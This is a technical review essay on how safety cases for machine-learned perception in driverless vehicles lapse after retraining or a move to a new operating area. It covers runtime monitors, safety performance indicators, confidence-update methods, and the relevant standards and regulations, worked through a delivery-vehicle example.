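After editing ordinary software, engineers often save effort by rerunning only the tests that the edit could affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) addresses the problem of choosing those tests for systems built from several learned modules, a case earlier research had largely neglected. Retraining a module doesn't produce a list of edited lines, so engineers can't choose tests by tracing which code changed.

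*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers an argument template for systems that change continually. The template includes the claim that the new version is as safe as the previous one, with regression tests among the evidence, but the company still has to decide what to compare. For the delivery vehicle, comparing only the detectors would miss the effect that Terrosi and colleagues found.

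Researchers disagree about whether an old version's good safety record is evidence that a new version is safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reliability tests must use the same version of the software, and that data from earlier versions of a learned component probably can't be reused because nobody can explain what changed inside it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a statistical method for carrying over some of the evidence. The method works for a new version as well as a new environment, but it requires a judgement about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

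That judgement is harder to support for a retrained model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues could use weather and traffic statistics to support their confidence that summer driving is no worse than winter driving. A higher recall figure is weaker support for the belief that a vehicle with a new detector is no worse, because C5 was also better than C2 when tested alone. The old record may deserve some weight, but only after a joint test of the detector and the monitor gives the company a reason for that belief.

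The gap that Picardi and colleagues described in 2023 had not closed by October 2026. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists principled rules for how evidence should change after deployment as a research need.

### Which claims survive each repair

For the delivery vehicle, the table shows the effect of each repair itself, assuming the company has already counted pedestrians in town B and confirmed that the old recall figures for clear days and rainy nights hold there.

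| Claim | Leave out fog | Test the same model in fog | Retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2: right requirement | Recheck for the hazard of stopping in fog | Keep | Keep |
| G3: data cover the domain | Keep | Add the foggy test images | Renew for the new training and test data |
| G4.DAY and G4.RAIN: recall | Keep | Keep | Retest, starting with the old images |
| G4.FOG: recall in fog | Not needed | Supported if the results are good enough | Test on foggy images not used in training |
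| G4.MIX: shares of pedestrians | Recount if the timetable changes | Keep | Keep |
| G5: installed model and delay | Keep | Keep | Check the new file; keep the delay if the design is the same |
| G6: monitor | Test that it keeps the vehicle out of fog | Test in fog | Retest with the new detector in all conditions |

P4 holds best in the middle column, where the only changes are additions. In the last column, only G2, G4.MIX and part of G5 keep their support without further checks, even though the table describes a single change intended to improve one component.

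The items in that column take different amounts of work. The company can rerun the clear-day and rainy-night tests overnight on images it already owns. Collecting new foggy images may take a season, and the company has to repeat the joint test of the detector and monitor after every later retraining.

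## How an operator learns that a claim has lapsed

The company knows about the fog in town B because it chose to go there. But fog could come to town A in an unusual autumn, or a weekly market could open along the delivery route, and the company might not hear about either. Noticing the change is step 1 of Kelly and McDermid's method, and tracing can't begin until somebody does.

A lapsed claim about a mechanical part is easier to notice than one about a learned perception system. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, describe a method for driverless factory vehicles. Engineers compare the failure rate they assumed for each critical component, often taken from a handbook, with the rate they see in service. If the observed rate exceeds the limit in the component's contract, they revisit the parts of the fault tree and the GSN argument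 that the contract lists. This works because somebody usually notices a broken component eventually. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the miss goes uncounted unless the vehicle hits the pedestrian or somebody else saw them.

### Deriving monitors from the argument

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) uses the safety case to decide what to monitor. Engineers go through the GSN argument element by element and ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each one. They write each answer as a "challenge claim" and note what evidence would show it to be true. For each piece of evidence, they specify what to monitor, how to judge the data and what value triggers a review.

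One example is the claim that a self-driving car's object detector meets its safety requirement. Missed pedestrians would be evidence that the detector performs worse in operation than the requirement allows, so the engineers monitor misses across the whole fleet and start a review if the rate per 1,000 miles is more than 10% above the rate in the test results. The detector comfortably beat the requirement in testing, so it may still meet the requirement when it crosses this threshold, which gives the engineers time to investigate.

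Their other monitors include these:

| What could defeat the argument | What engineers monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
| Somebody changes the vehicle | Reports of changes to sensors, processors and similar parts | Any such report |
| The camera is out of adjustment | Calibration records | More than 6 months since the last calibration |
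| Somebody changes the detector | Software version | An unapproved version is running |

The second row would have revealed the lowered camera that left G4.DAY unmarked. The first row might reveal town B's cobbles, but its alarm would lead an engineer to the test data, and the engineer would still have to think of the stopping distance in the hazard analysis.

Much like a mark in tracing, a trigger puts a claim in question without defeating it, and it starts an impact assessment. If the fleet misses too many pedestrians, the streets may differ from those the developers expected, another subsystem may be performing badly, or the trigger may be set wrongly. The problem may also affect only one region. The engineers then either record a rebuttal, for example that a second sensor is detecting the missed pedestrians, or act by lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain conditions or grounding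 the fleet.

The vehicle meets three times as many pedestrians in town B as in town A, so with the same recall it would miss about three times as many over the same distance, and the trigger on missed pedestrians would go off. This monitor protects G4, the claim about recall, but the extra pedestrians undermine G2, the claim that the required recall is the right one. The alarm would therefore reveal a lapse that the trace can miss, unless the engineer checked recall, found it unchanged and dismissed the alarm.

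A 10% margin is also small compared with chance variation. Suppose the tests implied 10 misses per 1,000 miles. If the misses are independent and the true rate hasn't changed, about 30% of 1,000-mile periods will still have 12 or more misses. Distinguishing a 10% rise from chance takes roughly 400 misses, or 40,000 miles, which is more than 3,500 hours of driving at the delivery vehicle's 18 km/h.

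Hawkins and Ryan Conmy had not yet evaluated their method in operation. The method makes the choice of monitors easier to defend because it links each monitor to a claim. But it only covers foreseeable challenges, and it doesn't resolve how to count the pedestrians a fleet fails to detect.

### Safety performance indicators

The UL 4600 standard requires developers to attach measurements of this kind to their safety cases and calls them safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim so that crossing the threshold counts against that claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that in the standard's terms a crossed threshold means the claim is violated, but a claim can also be violated when none of its indicators has crossed its threshold.

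For example, the company could count how often the vehicle first detects a pedestrian at less than the 8 metres that the hazard analysis requires. A rise in these late detections would count against G4. But the count leaves out pedestrians the detector never finds, so the indicator would improve if the detector got worse and missed the people it now detects late.

The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm or near misses that have already happened, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of them beforehand. Unexpected activations of a fail-safe are a leading indicator. The standard does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, and the outdated limit in G2 shows why. In town B, that limit allows one dangerous miss every three years and four months. Even at that rate, there is a 74% chance that the first year will pass without one, so a count of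 dangerous misses would probably give the company no reason to look at G2 that year.

A leading indicator gives earlier warning only if it predicts harm. UL 4600 therefore recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later data from the lagging ones, and recalibrating the leading indicators. It also requires developers to reconsider the indicators when they update the software, and to record which version of each component the data came from. The version matters because a monitor's coverage can change with the controller, as it did in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, and an average over two controllers would not describe the monitor's coverage with either one.

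### Checking the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues use GSN to set out the argument for relying on indicators. The top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. It rests on three claims: that the developers have defined the right indicators, that they collect and analyse violations in time, and that they respond adequately.

The researchers then challenge their own argument, in the same way as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy. They list eleven challenges, including that no set of indicators can cover an open environment, that a warning may come too late, and that a response may not work. To find out whether these challenges have come true, they propose eight further monitors, which they call meta-SPIs. Some of them detect that:

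- losses occur although no indicator lower in the argument has crossed its threshold;
- an indicator crosses its threshold again before anyone has finished analysing the previous time;
- nobody can find the cause of a violation;
- violations continue after the company has restricted the vehicle's operation.

The first of these bears on P1, the premise that every dependency that matters is in the record. Suppose near misses rise in town B while recall, delay and hours in fog all stay within their thresholds. Then either one of those thresholds is wrong or safety depends on something that nobody is measuring, such as grip on cobbles. A rise in near misses can therefore reveal that a dependency is missing from the record, which no tracing rule can do. But this evidence arrives only after the near misses have happened, and it doesn't show which dependency is missing.

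Ratiu and colleagues describe their argument as initial work and have not yet tried the meta-SPIs on a fleet. Their list doesn't solve the statistical problem either. If losses are rare, a monitor for losses that occur without a warning will also have very little data.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

The monitor behind G6 doesn't count failures. It measures how far each input departs from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

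Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three kinds of monitor that people often confuse. The first checks whether the system is inside its operating domain, usually with other sensors. The second checks whether the input resembles the training data, without considering how the model processes it. The third examines the model's internal values or output for signs that the model is failing.

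They built a simple version of each for a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude. The unfamiliarity monitor calculates four properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The last monitor compares the detector's internal values with those from its past correct detections.

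The detector made an error on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The unfamiliarity monitor rejected 20% of the images that the detector got wrong and 19% of those it got right, which is barely better than rejecting images at random. The monitor of internal values also rejected 20% of the images the detector got wrong, but only 8% of those it got right. All three monitors together rejected about half of the errors, but also 39% of the images the detector got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system which rejects so much good input is not yet available enough for safety-critical use.

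They then added artificial fog to the same images, with these results for the unfamiliarity monitor:

| Fog | Images the detector got wrong | Share of those rejected | Share of correctly handled images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% | 94% |

In heavy fog, the monitor rejected nearly every image, although the detector still got 71% of them right. The monitor responded strongly to the fog but did not distinguish the dangerous foggy images from the rest. A vehicle that stopped at each alarm would therefore be stationary for most of a foggy dawn. The alarms would be more useful to an engineer, who could see the share of rejected images rise from 19% to 95%, conclude that the streets no longer resembled the test data, and start a trace from C1 or A1.

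More advanced measures of unfamiliarity have the same weakness. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether three such measures could predict when a detector had missed a person in everyday photographs. They scored each measure by the probability that it gives a higher alarm to a randomly chosen image where the detector missed a person than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 50%, and the three measures scored between 52.5% and 54.3%. The photographs were of familiar kinds, and the detector had missed people for reasons other than novelty. Hodge and colleagues describe such cases as gaps within the region that a model has learned, where it had data but learned badly from them.

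*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that many of these methods measure whether an input produces unusual internal values or an unconfident answer, not whether it comes from a different distribution. If a detector has never learned to register a feature, such as a white coat against fog, its internal values may be ordinary when that feature appears.

### Predicting failures directly

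Zimmermann and colleagues did much better, scoring 92.9%, with a monitor trained on the detector's failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a large general-purpose vision model's description of the same image, and learns from labelled examples which kinds of mismatch accompany a missed person. When the monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

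The improvement was much smaller in images of rain, snow and fog, where recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor had learned from ordinary photographs, and the researchers kept the same threshold, as a company would have to if it had no labelled images from the new environment. The evidence for such a monitor is therefore also a test score, which can lapse for the same reasons as the detector's. If the company used one in the vehicle, the move to town B would put both G4 and G6 in doubt.

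Predicting misses also remains difficult on familiar data. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a LiDAR detector by tracking its internal values over several frames, because a pedestrian often disappears gradually behind a parked car. The detector missed a road user in the area ahead of the vehicle in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. Tracking four frames instead of one helped a little, but to flag 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. Only about 18% of its alarms would then be right, compared with 15% for frames picked at random. Monitors that relied on the detector's confidence did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more high-confidence detections.

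All these experiments used labelled data, so the researchers knew which people the detector had missed. In operation, people can look for misses by reviewing a sample of the recordings, which must include images in which the detector reported nothing. This is slow, as Priye and colleagues found when their monitor, given 5% of the correct labels, rarely detected a small change. The company can find some misses with less work by comparing the camera with another sensor or by checking earlier frames, since a pedestrian first detected at 6 metres was probably visible at 8. Neither method finds a person whom every sensor missed in every frame.

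### A confidence figure that changes in operation

If an SPI's threshold is crossed, the claim is violated; otherwise, the claim stands as before. A year without violations does not change the argument, and one violation counts the same after a year as after a day. The alternative is to give each claim a degree of confidence and adjust it as data arrive. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the broader idea of updating a safety case during operation, under the name "dynamic safety case".

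*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, by Herd, Jessica Kelly and two colleagues, does this with the opinion formulas that CUBICS uses for test data. These formulas divide each count by the number of observations plus 2. The paper's traffic-cone detector found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and a disbelief of 0.043.

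They then run the detector in a driving simulator. The indicator compares its output in each frame with the cones that are really there, within a set distance. If the detector misses at least half of them, the frame counts as a violation. After every 10 frames, the method forms an opinion about the indicator. Suppose 8 frames are good and 2 are violations:

belief = 8 / (8 + 2 + 2) = 0.67

disbelief = 2 / (8 + 2 + 2) = 0.17

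uncertainty = 2 / (8 + 2 + 2) = 0.17

To update the claim, the method first merges the window's opinion with the existing one as additional evidence, which reduces uncertainty. It then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence that the indicator has failed. Confidence in the claim rises slowly when there are no violations and drops immediately when violations occur.

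The second step makes a large difference. If the researchers only added the 8 and 2 to the test counts, belief would fall from 0.956 to 0.955, which nobody would notice. Moving a sixth of the belief to disbelief, for example, would reduce it to about 0.80. Herd and colleagues deliberately depart from ordinary probability so that a violation prompts a quick response. As a result, the figure no longer estimates recall or the probability that the claim is true, so an engineer needs some other basis for deciding how low is too low.

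In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. Belief rose steadily during a drive without violations. A short night drive produced little data, so much of the uncertainty remained.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a good frame. A frame with ten cones passes if the detector finds six of them. A detector that found 60% of the cones in every frame would therefore never violate the indicator, and confidence would keep rising in a claim based on a test recall of 95.7%. Frames with no cones also pass. For the delivery vehicle, a similar rule would raise confidence in pedestrian detection while it drove along empty streets. The company could avoid both problems by leaving out frames without pedestrians and setting the threshold closer to the recall it claims.

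The method also assumes that the windows are independent. At 10 frames a second, each window lasts one second, so a cone hidden in one window is probably still hidden in the next. Ten windows may contain little more information than one, but the formula reduces uncertainty as if they contained ten times as much. Herd and colleagues plan to model this correlation in later work. They also had the correct answers, because the simulator provides the position of every cone. On a real street, the company would have to use reviewed samples or another sensor instead, which would make the counts smaller and less reliable.

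A single figure for G4 would also mix different situations. Misses in the fog at dawn would lower it, and a clear afternoon would raise it again without providing any new evidence about fog. Separate opinions for G4.DAY, G4.RAIN and G4.FOG would prevent this.

### Updating the estimate of risk

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use ordinary probability to connect the measurements to the risk of an accident. Their example is a self-taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the network can't detect the runway's centre line, a safeguard should disengage it in time. In testing, the safeguard worked in 24 of 32 cases.

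They represent the safeguard's unknown probability of success, *p*, by a beta distribution, which has two parameters that act as counts of successes and failures. After testing, it is Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 24/32 = 0.75. Suppose the safeguard then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations, after the operator has relaxed it to get aircraft off the runway sooner. Bayes' theorem simply adds the new counts:

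Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30/42 ≈ 0.714

They also raise their estimate of how often the centre line is hidden from 5% to 6.7%. With both figures in the risk model, the estimated probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway rises from about 16 in a million to 24 in a million, which is 1.49 times the approved level but still in the "low" risk category. If the operator then relaxes the emergency braking too, the estimate rises to 240 in a million, which is 15 times the approved level and above the permitted limit, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

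Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift" and distinguish it from drift in the operating environment. Their method can represent environmental drift by updating the probabilities of events such as a hidden centre line. These updates require careful counting. In the example, they treat the other six operations as successes of the safeguard, but count the centre line as hidden in only four of the ten operations. If it was hidden in all ten, its estimated frequency would be 20/210, or 9.5%.

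The same example shows a weakness of simple thresholds. Denney and Pai set the safeguard's indicator at no more than 2 failures in 10 operations, so 4 failures violate it. But a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 47% chance of failing at least 3 times in 10 operations, and about a 22% chance of failing at least 4 times. The indicator produces a definite yes or no from very little evidence, and the small change from 0.75 to 0.714 better reflects how weak that evidence is.

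In a new environment, however, this caution can hide a real change. The calculation treats the old tests and the new operations as samples of the same thing. Denney and Pai state that the safety case must show that testing represents operation, but a move to town B puts that assumption (A1) in doubt. Suppose the company samples 300 pedestrians on clear days in town B and the detector finds 165, a recall of 0.55. Adding them to town A's 2,758 found and 1,484 missed gives a mean of 0.644, still above the illustrative requirement of 0.63. The new sample alone has a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.61, entirely below the requirement. The larger the old test, the longer it takes to see from the pooled data that the old test no longer applies.

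Herd and colleagues' rule would react sooner because it penalises violations regardless of the amount of earlier evidence. But Denney and Pai's gives a probability of harm, which the operator can compare with an approved limit. The company could use the first as an alarm and the second to assess the risk, as long as it kept town B's data separate until it had a reason to pool them.

### A falling number and a marked branch

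If confidence in G4 falls over a week in town A, the engineer learns roughly when the trouble began and whether it is getting worse, which a mark on a branch doesn't show. Disbelief and uncertainty also help to distinguish a claim that is probably false from one that lacks evidence. Nobody has to identify the cause beforehand. If the stallholders from town B's market came to town A in their white coats, confidence would fall even though clothing appears nowhere in the argument, provided that somebody counted the stallholders the detector missed.

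The engineer still needs the cause to know which other claims may have lapsed. Under Kelly and McDermid's rules, doubt about G4 calls into question its links to G1, Sn3 and its context. It doesn't lead directly to G3, about the coverage of the data, or to G6, about the monitor. If the cause is fog, G3 and G6 have lapsed too. The engineer reaches them by checking whether C1 still describes the streets, finding that it doesn't, and starting a second trace from C1. If the cause is a scratched lens, the second trace should start from the condition of the camera, and the coverage report may still be valid.

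The trace can also give an earlier warning. When the company adds fog to C1, it can mark G4 the same day, before the vehicle has driven in fog. Neither confidence figure would change until results came in from the street, and some of those results would be missed pedestrians. The mark also stays until somebody clears it, whereas a confidence figure may recover during a week of clear mornings.

The company could therefore let the trace change the number. Herd and colleagues suggest increasing a claim's uncertainty when no fresh evidence has arrived for some time, and a mark could increase it immediately. G4.FOG would start with an uncertainty of 1. The small first trial would turn 0.71 of that into disbelief and 0.21 into belief, which is too large a change if everyone in the trial was in one picture. For G4.DAY, the company would have to decide how much of town A's belief to turn into uncertainty,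 and it has no formula for that until it tests the detector on clear days in town B.

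## What standards, regulators and developers require before operation in a new place

The company's safety case has to meet industry standards and a regulator has to accept it, so the company cannot decide alone how much of town A's evidence to carry over to town B. As of December 2026, the standards require engineers to work out what a change affects but don't specify how. Regulators ask for a safety case that covers the new conditions, and California's also ask for a minimum number of test miles.

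### The vehicle standards

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists the standard's main tools as hazard analysis, safety goals, and links from each requirement to its tests. According to Cârlan and colleagues, the evidence in a safety case under this standard consists of other documents, such as the list of hazards and the requirements. When one of those documents changes, engineers analyse the impact and update the case. But driving the vehicle to a new town does not itself change any document, so nothing prompts engineers to start the analysis.

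UL 4600 avoids this problem by making a change in the intended environment a reason in itself to revisit the safety case. It also strongly recommends software tools for the analysis. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) gets a similar result from ISO 26262 by treating the description of the operating domain as a safety document. The description then needs an identifier, a status and an owner, and engineers must analyse the impact of each edit. Adding fog to C1 would therefore start an analysis, but the cobbles would do so only if the description had an entry for road surface.

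ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either from the limits of a system's performance or from foreseeable misuse. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in fog even though the camera works and the software runs as its developers built it. A company that follows the standard looks for conditions within the operating domain that expose those limits, so it has to look again when it widens the domain.

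ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a safety lifecycle for AI components in which developers trace each safety requirement to the matching data requirement and back. They also monitor the component and manage changes after deployment.

Two-way links of this kind would help with G2, whose limit on dangerous misses has to fall from 1 in 100,000 encounters to 1 in 300,000 for town B. Supporting the old limit with 95% confidence requires about 300,000 independent test encounters without a dangerous miss, and the new limit requires about 900,000. An engineer who corrects the limit could follow the link to the data and see that a test set of the old size is now too small.

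Engineers can trace links like these, but they still need rules for deciding which linked claims are in doubt. Cârlan and colleagues found no technique for this in ISO 26262 or in any other industry's standards, though their search ended in 2020, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared.

### How engineers do the analysis

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) describes what engineers did without a prescribed method. It is based on interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India who worked on one company's industrial control system, which dated from the 1980s and had over a million lines of code. Before changing any of the system, a developer had to fill in a form about which files, documents and tests the change would affect. The completed forms were an important part of the safety case.

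The engineers did about one analysis a week on average, and Borg and colleagues estimate that this took each of them 50 to 100 hours a year, though that total is rough. Four engineers said an analysis took 4 to 6 hours on average, which at one a week would be more than 200 hours a year. But a senior engineer thought a typical developer did only 20 a year for bug corrections, which at 4 hours each would be 80 hours. Some of the disagreement comes from what people counted, because a developer has to investigate a bug anyway, and filling in the form requires much of the same work.

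The engineers found it easier to identify the affected code than the affected requirements, documents and tests. One recalled having to "hunt down key people" to find out what depended on what. Another, who had no way to check the finished form, said, "I am the judge." Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed old changes in machine-learning projects, which is one way to provide such a check because it shows afterwards which results should have been redone.

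None of the form's 12 questions is about the operating environment. The process began with a problem report or a planned change to the system, so developers would have had no reason to fill in a form when a customer installed the same controller in a different kind of plant. IEC 61508, the general safety standard that the company followed, has a similar emphasis on changes to the system. Its impact analysis must establish which software modules a modification affects and which earlier safety activities engineers must repeat. The delivery vehicle's move to town B would affect no software modules, but engineers would have to repeat many safety activities.

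The other study, de la Vara and colleagues' survey of engineers in industry, covered changes to safety evidence more widely. According to Cârlan and colleagues' account of the survey, requirements were the documents most prone to change, but safety analyses, test results and the trace links themselves also changed often. Changes to the links complicate tracing because engineers have to keep the links up to date as well as the items they connect.

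Both studies predate most work on safety cases for learned components, so the figure of 50 to 100 hours is of little use for predicting how much work the move to town B would take. It covers the time spent finding out what a change affects. For a detector, getting the new data is likely to take more work.

### York's guidance on defining the domain

The standards leave each company to decide how to show that its description of the operating domain is good enough. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for showing this. SACE covers the whole autonomous system and leaves learned components to AMLAS. Most of the changes in version 1.1 (July 2026) concern verification, so the advice on operating domains is largely unchanged from the first issue in 2022.

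In SACE, the operating context consists of a model of the conditions, a list of what the system does by itself, and a set of scenarios, such as a robot and a person approaching the same corner from different directions. Developers attach this context to a claim, just as the delivery company attaches C1 to G1. They also mark the attachment with a black square, which means they must justify the context in a second argument. There they have to show that the model includes every element of the environment that could affect safe operation and describes each one in enough detail.

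At least for the environment, this is close to P1, the premise that the record contains every dependency that matters. Graydon worried that an arrow to C1 could imply such a claim without anyone checking it. Under SACE, the claim appears in the diagram, and a regulator can ask for the evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of a model with too little detail. An office robot's model may include doors but not what they are made of, even though some sensors can't detect translucent doors. A shuttle bus's model may include people without distinguishing children from adults. The delivery company could make the same mistake by listing pedestrians but not their clothing. Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable.

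A validation report provides the evidence for completeness, but it can only give reasons to think that little is missing. Hawkins and colleagues recommend review by experienced people with different backgrounds, simulations that help the reviewers picture each scenario, and comparison with data from systems already in operation. For town B, field data would probably be more useful than review. Reviewers who all know town A may share unwritten assumptions based on it, but a few days of driving in town B with a person at the controls, including some brake tests, would reveal the cobbles.

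SACE also requires a separate claim that the system stays safe outside its operating context. This covers accidental excursions and planned periods when a person takes control. Developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a way to keep risk low while outside. If the delivery company removes fog from C1, its evidence that the vehicle will avoid fog, or respond safely to it, belongs under this claim.

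This claim would not justify a regular service in fog. To justify one, the company would have to add fog to the model and repeat the affected stages. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to move back and forth between stages in this way, but they give no rules for tracing a change from one stage to the next, so developers must judge which stages it affects.

SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the guidance covers only work before deployment and leaves safety management in operation to other documents. A company that follows SACE therefore begins service with a well-justified description of town A, but needs another method, such as safety performance indicators, to detect when that description is out of date.

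### The United Nations regulation

Safety cases for driverless vehicles are becoming an international legal requirement. The UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The rules exist in two versions with shared technical content, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. One is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide how to write it into their own law.

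The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month after adoption, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both versions require the manufacturer to make a safety case, consisting of claims, arguments and evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver within its operating domain. An authority or designated assessor reviews the case. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated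 Driving Systems* (2026). A company that enters a new town therefore has to convince the authority that its argument still holds there, because there is no standard test to pass.

Whether a manufacturer must change its safety case for a new place depends on the distinction between an operating domain, which is a set of conditions, and an area of operation, which is a geographic area. The drafting group has been working on guidance about this distinction. Wording summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) might allow a manufacturer to enter a new area without changing the domain, as long as it has considered the conditions there. The manufacturer has to amend the safety case if traffic laws or behaviour in the new area differ from those the system has shown it can handle.

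Fog at dawn is outside the delivery vehicle's approved domain, so the company could not treat the whole of town B as just another area. If it kept the vehicle parked in fog, the vehicle would operate only on clear days and rainy nights, which are already in C1, and the company could argue that the domain is unchanged. But it would be ignoring the cobbles and the extra pedestrians, which are the two reasons G2 has lapsed. The condition that the company must have considered the new environment could cover both, but only if "considered" means more than comparing town B with the entries in C1.

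WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed stricter wording in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the draft referred to areas with no new behaviours or traffic flows, and WMG wanted it to mention traffic density and types of moving object as well. Three times as many pedestrians would be a new density, so this wording would give the company a reason to reopen its safety case. It would not mention road surface, and the company would still have to trace the change in density to the hazard analysis.

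The guidance was still a draft in the summer, and a restructured version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The drafting group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations themselves.

National governments face a similar problem when they adopt rules that other countries helped to write, because those rules may not cover local conditions. Transport Canada's public consultation, *United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, asked whether Canadian driving conditions involve safety risks that the international text doesn't cover. China has published a mandatory national standard, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

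### California's permits

In May 2026, Inside Global Tech reported that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. The federal road safety agency had encouraged companies to publish their own safety assessments, but it did not approve or comment on them. Companies do need permits from individual states, and California has recently made its rules much stricter.

*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington, describes the autonomous vehicle rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised on 28 April. To get a permit, a manufacturer must now submit a safety case with evidence on at least 14 safety topics. The DMV assesses the substance of the case and may bring in outside experts. Some companies objected that this went beyond UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the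 DMV rejected the objection. Before allowing commercial service, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

A manufacturer also has to obtain a modified permit before making any of seven kinds of change, such as changing the level of automation or the days of operation. Each modification brings further requirements for test miles, safety-case material and other documents.

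Including the days of operation in the permit is sensible. If the delivery vehicle had a permit for weekdays and the company added Saturday, when there is a market, the number and mix of pedestrians would change, but the weather, streets and software would not. An engineer looking for new kinds of image might not notice the change, but the company would have to apply for a modified permit and so revisit the case.

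A list of this kind covers only changes that a manufacturer decides to make. If an unusual autumn brought fog to town A, the company would have no application to file. The DMV would have to rely on manufacturers' mandatory reports of collisions, system failures and stranded vehicles, which would omit most cases where the system missed a pedestrian. When the DMV learns of a problem, it can narrow the domain itself. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on location, speed and weather among the agency's powers.

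The number of additional test miles required for a change depends on the permit. The California DMV's proposed rules, in the version before the final one, set a minimum of 25,000 autonomous test miles for amending a deployment permit, except for heavy trucks. At the delivery vehicle's 18 km/h, that would take about 2,200 hours. If 10% of those hours were in fog at dawn, with two pedestrians an hour as in the earlier example, the vehicle would encounter about 450 people in fog. That would be enough to measure recall there to within 0.05, provided the encounters were independent and somebody counted the misses. A company that did all its testing at midday could meet the same minimum without learning anything about performance in fog.

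Driving the same distance would provide much less evidence about rare failures. The vehicle would meet about 17,000 pedestrians, using the earlier rates of 10 an hour on clear days, which make up 70% of the hours, and 3 an hour on rainy nights, which make up 20%. A vehicle with one dangerous miss in 30,000 encounters, a rate ten times the corrected limit for town B, would still have about a 56% chance of completing the test without one. The test could reveal a large unexpected problem, such as the cobbles, but it can't replace the argument that connects recall to risk.

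For heavy trucks, California requires a manufacturer to complete 500,000 test miles with a driver and 500,000 without one. According to the trucking magazine CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, up to 400,000 miles may come from other jurisdictions if the operating domain there was comparable to California's and the manufacturer supplies equivalent safety data. That limit seems to apply separately to each 500,000-mile requirement, because Covington gives the minimum within California as 200,000 miles.

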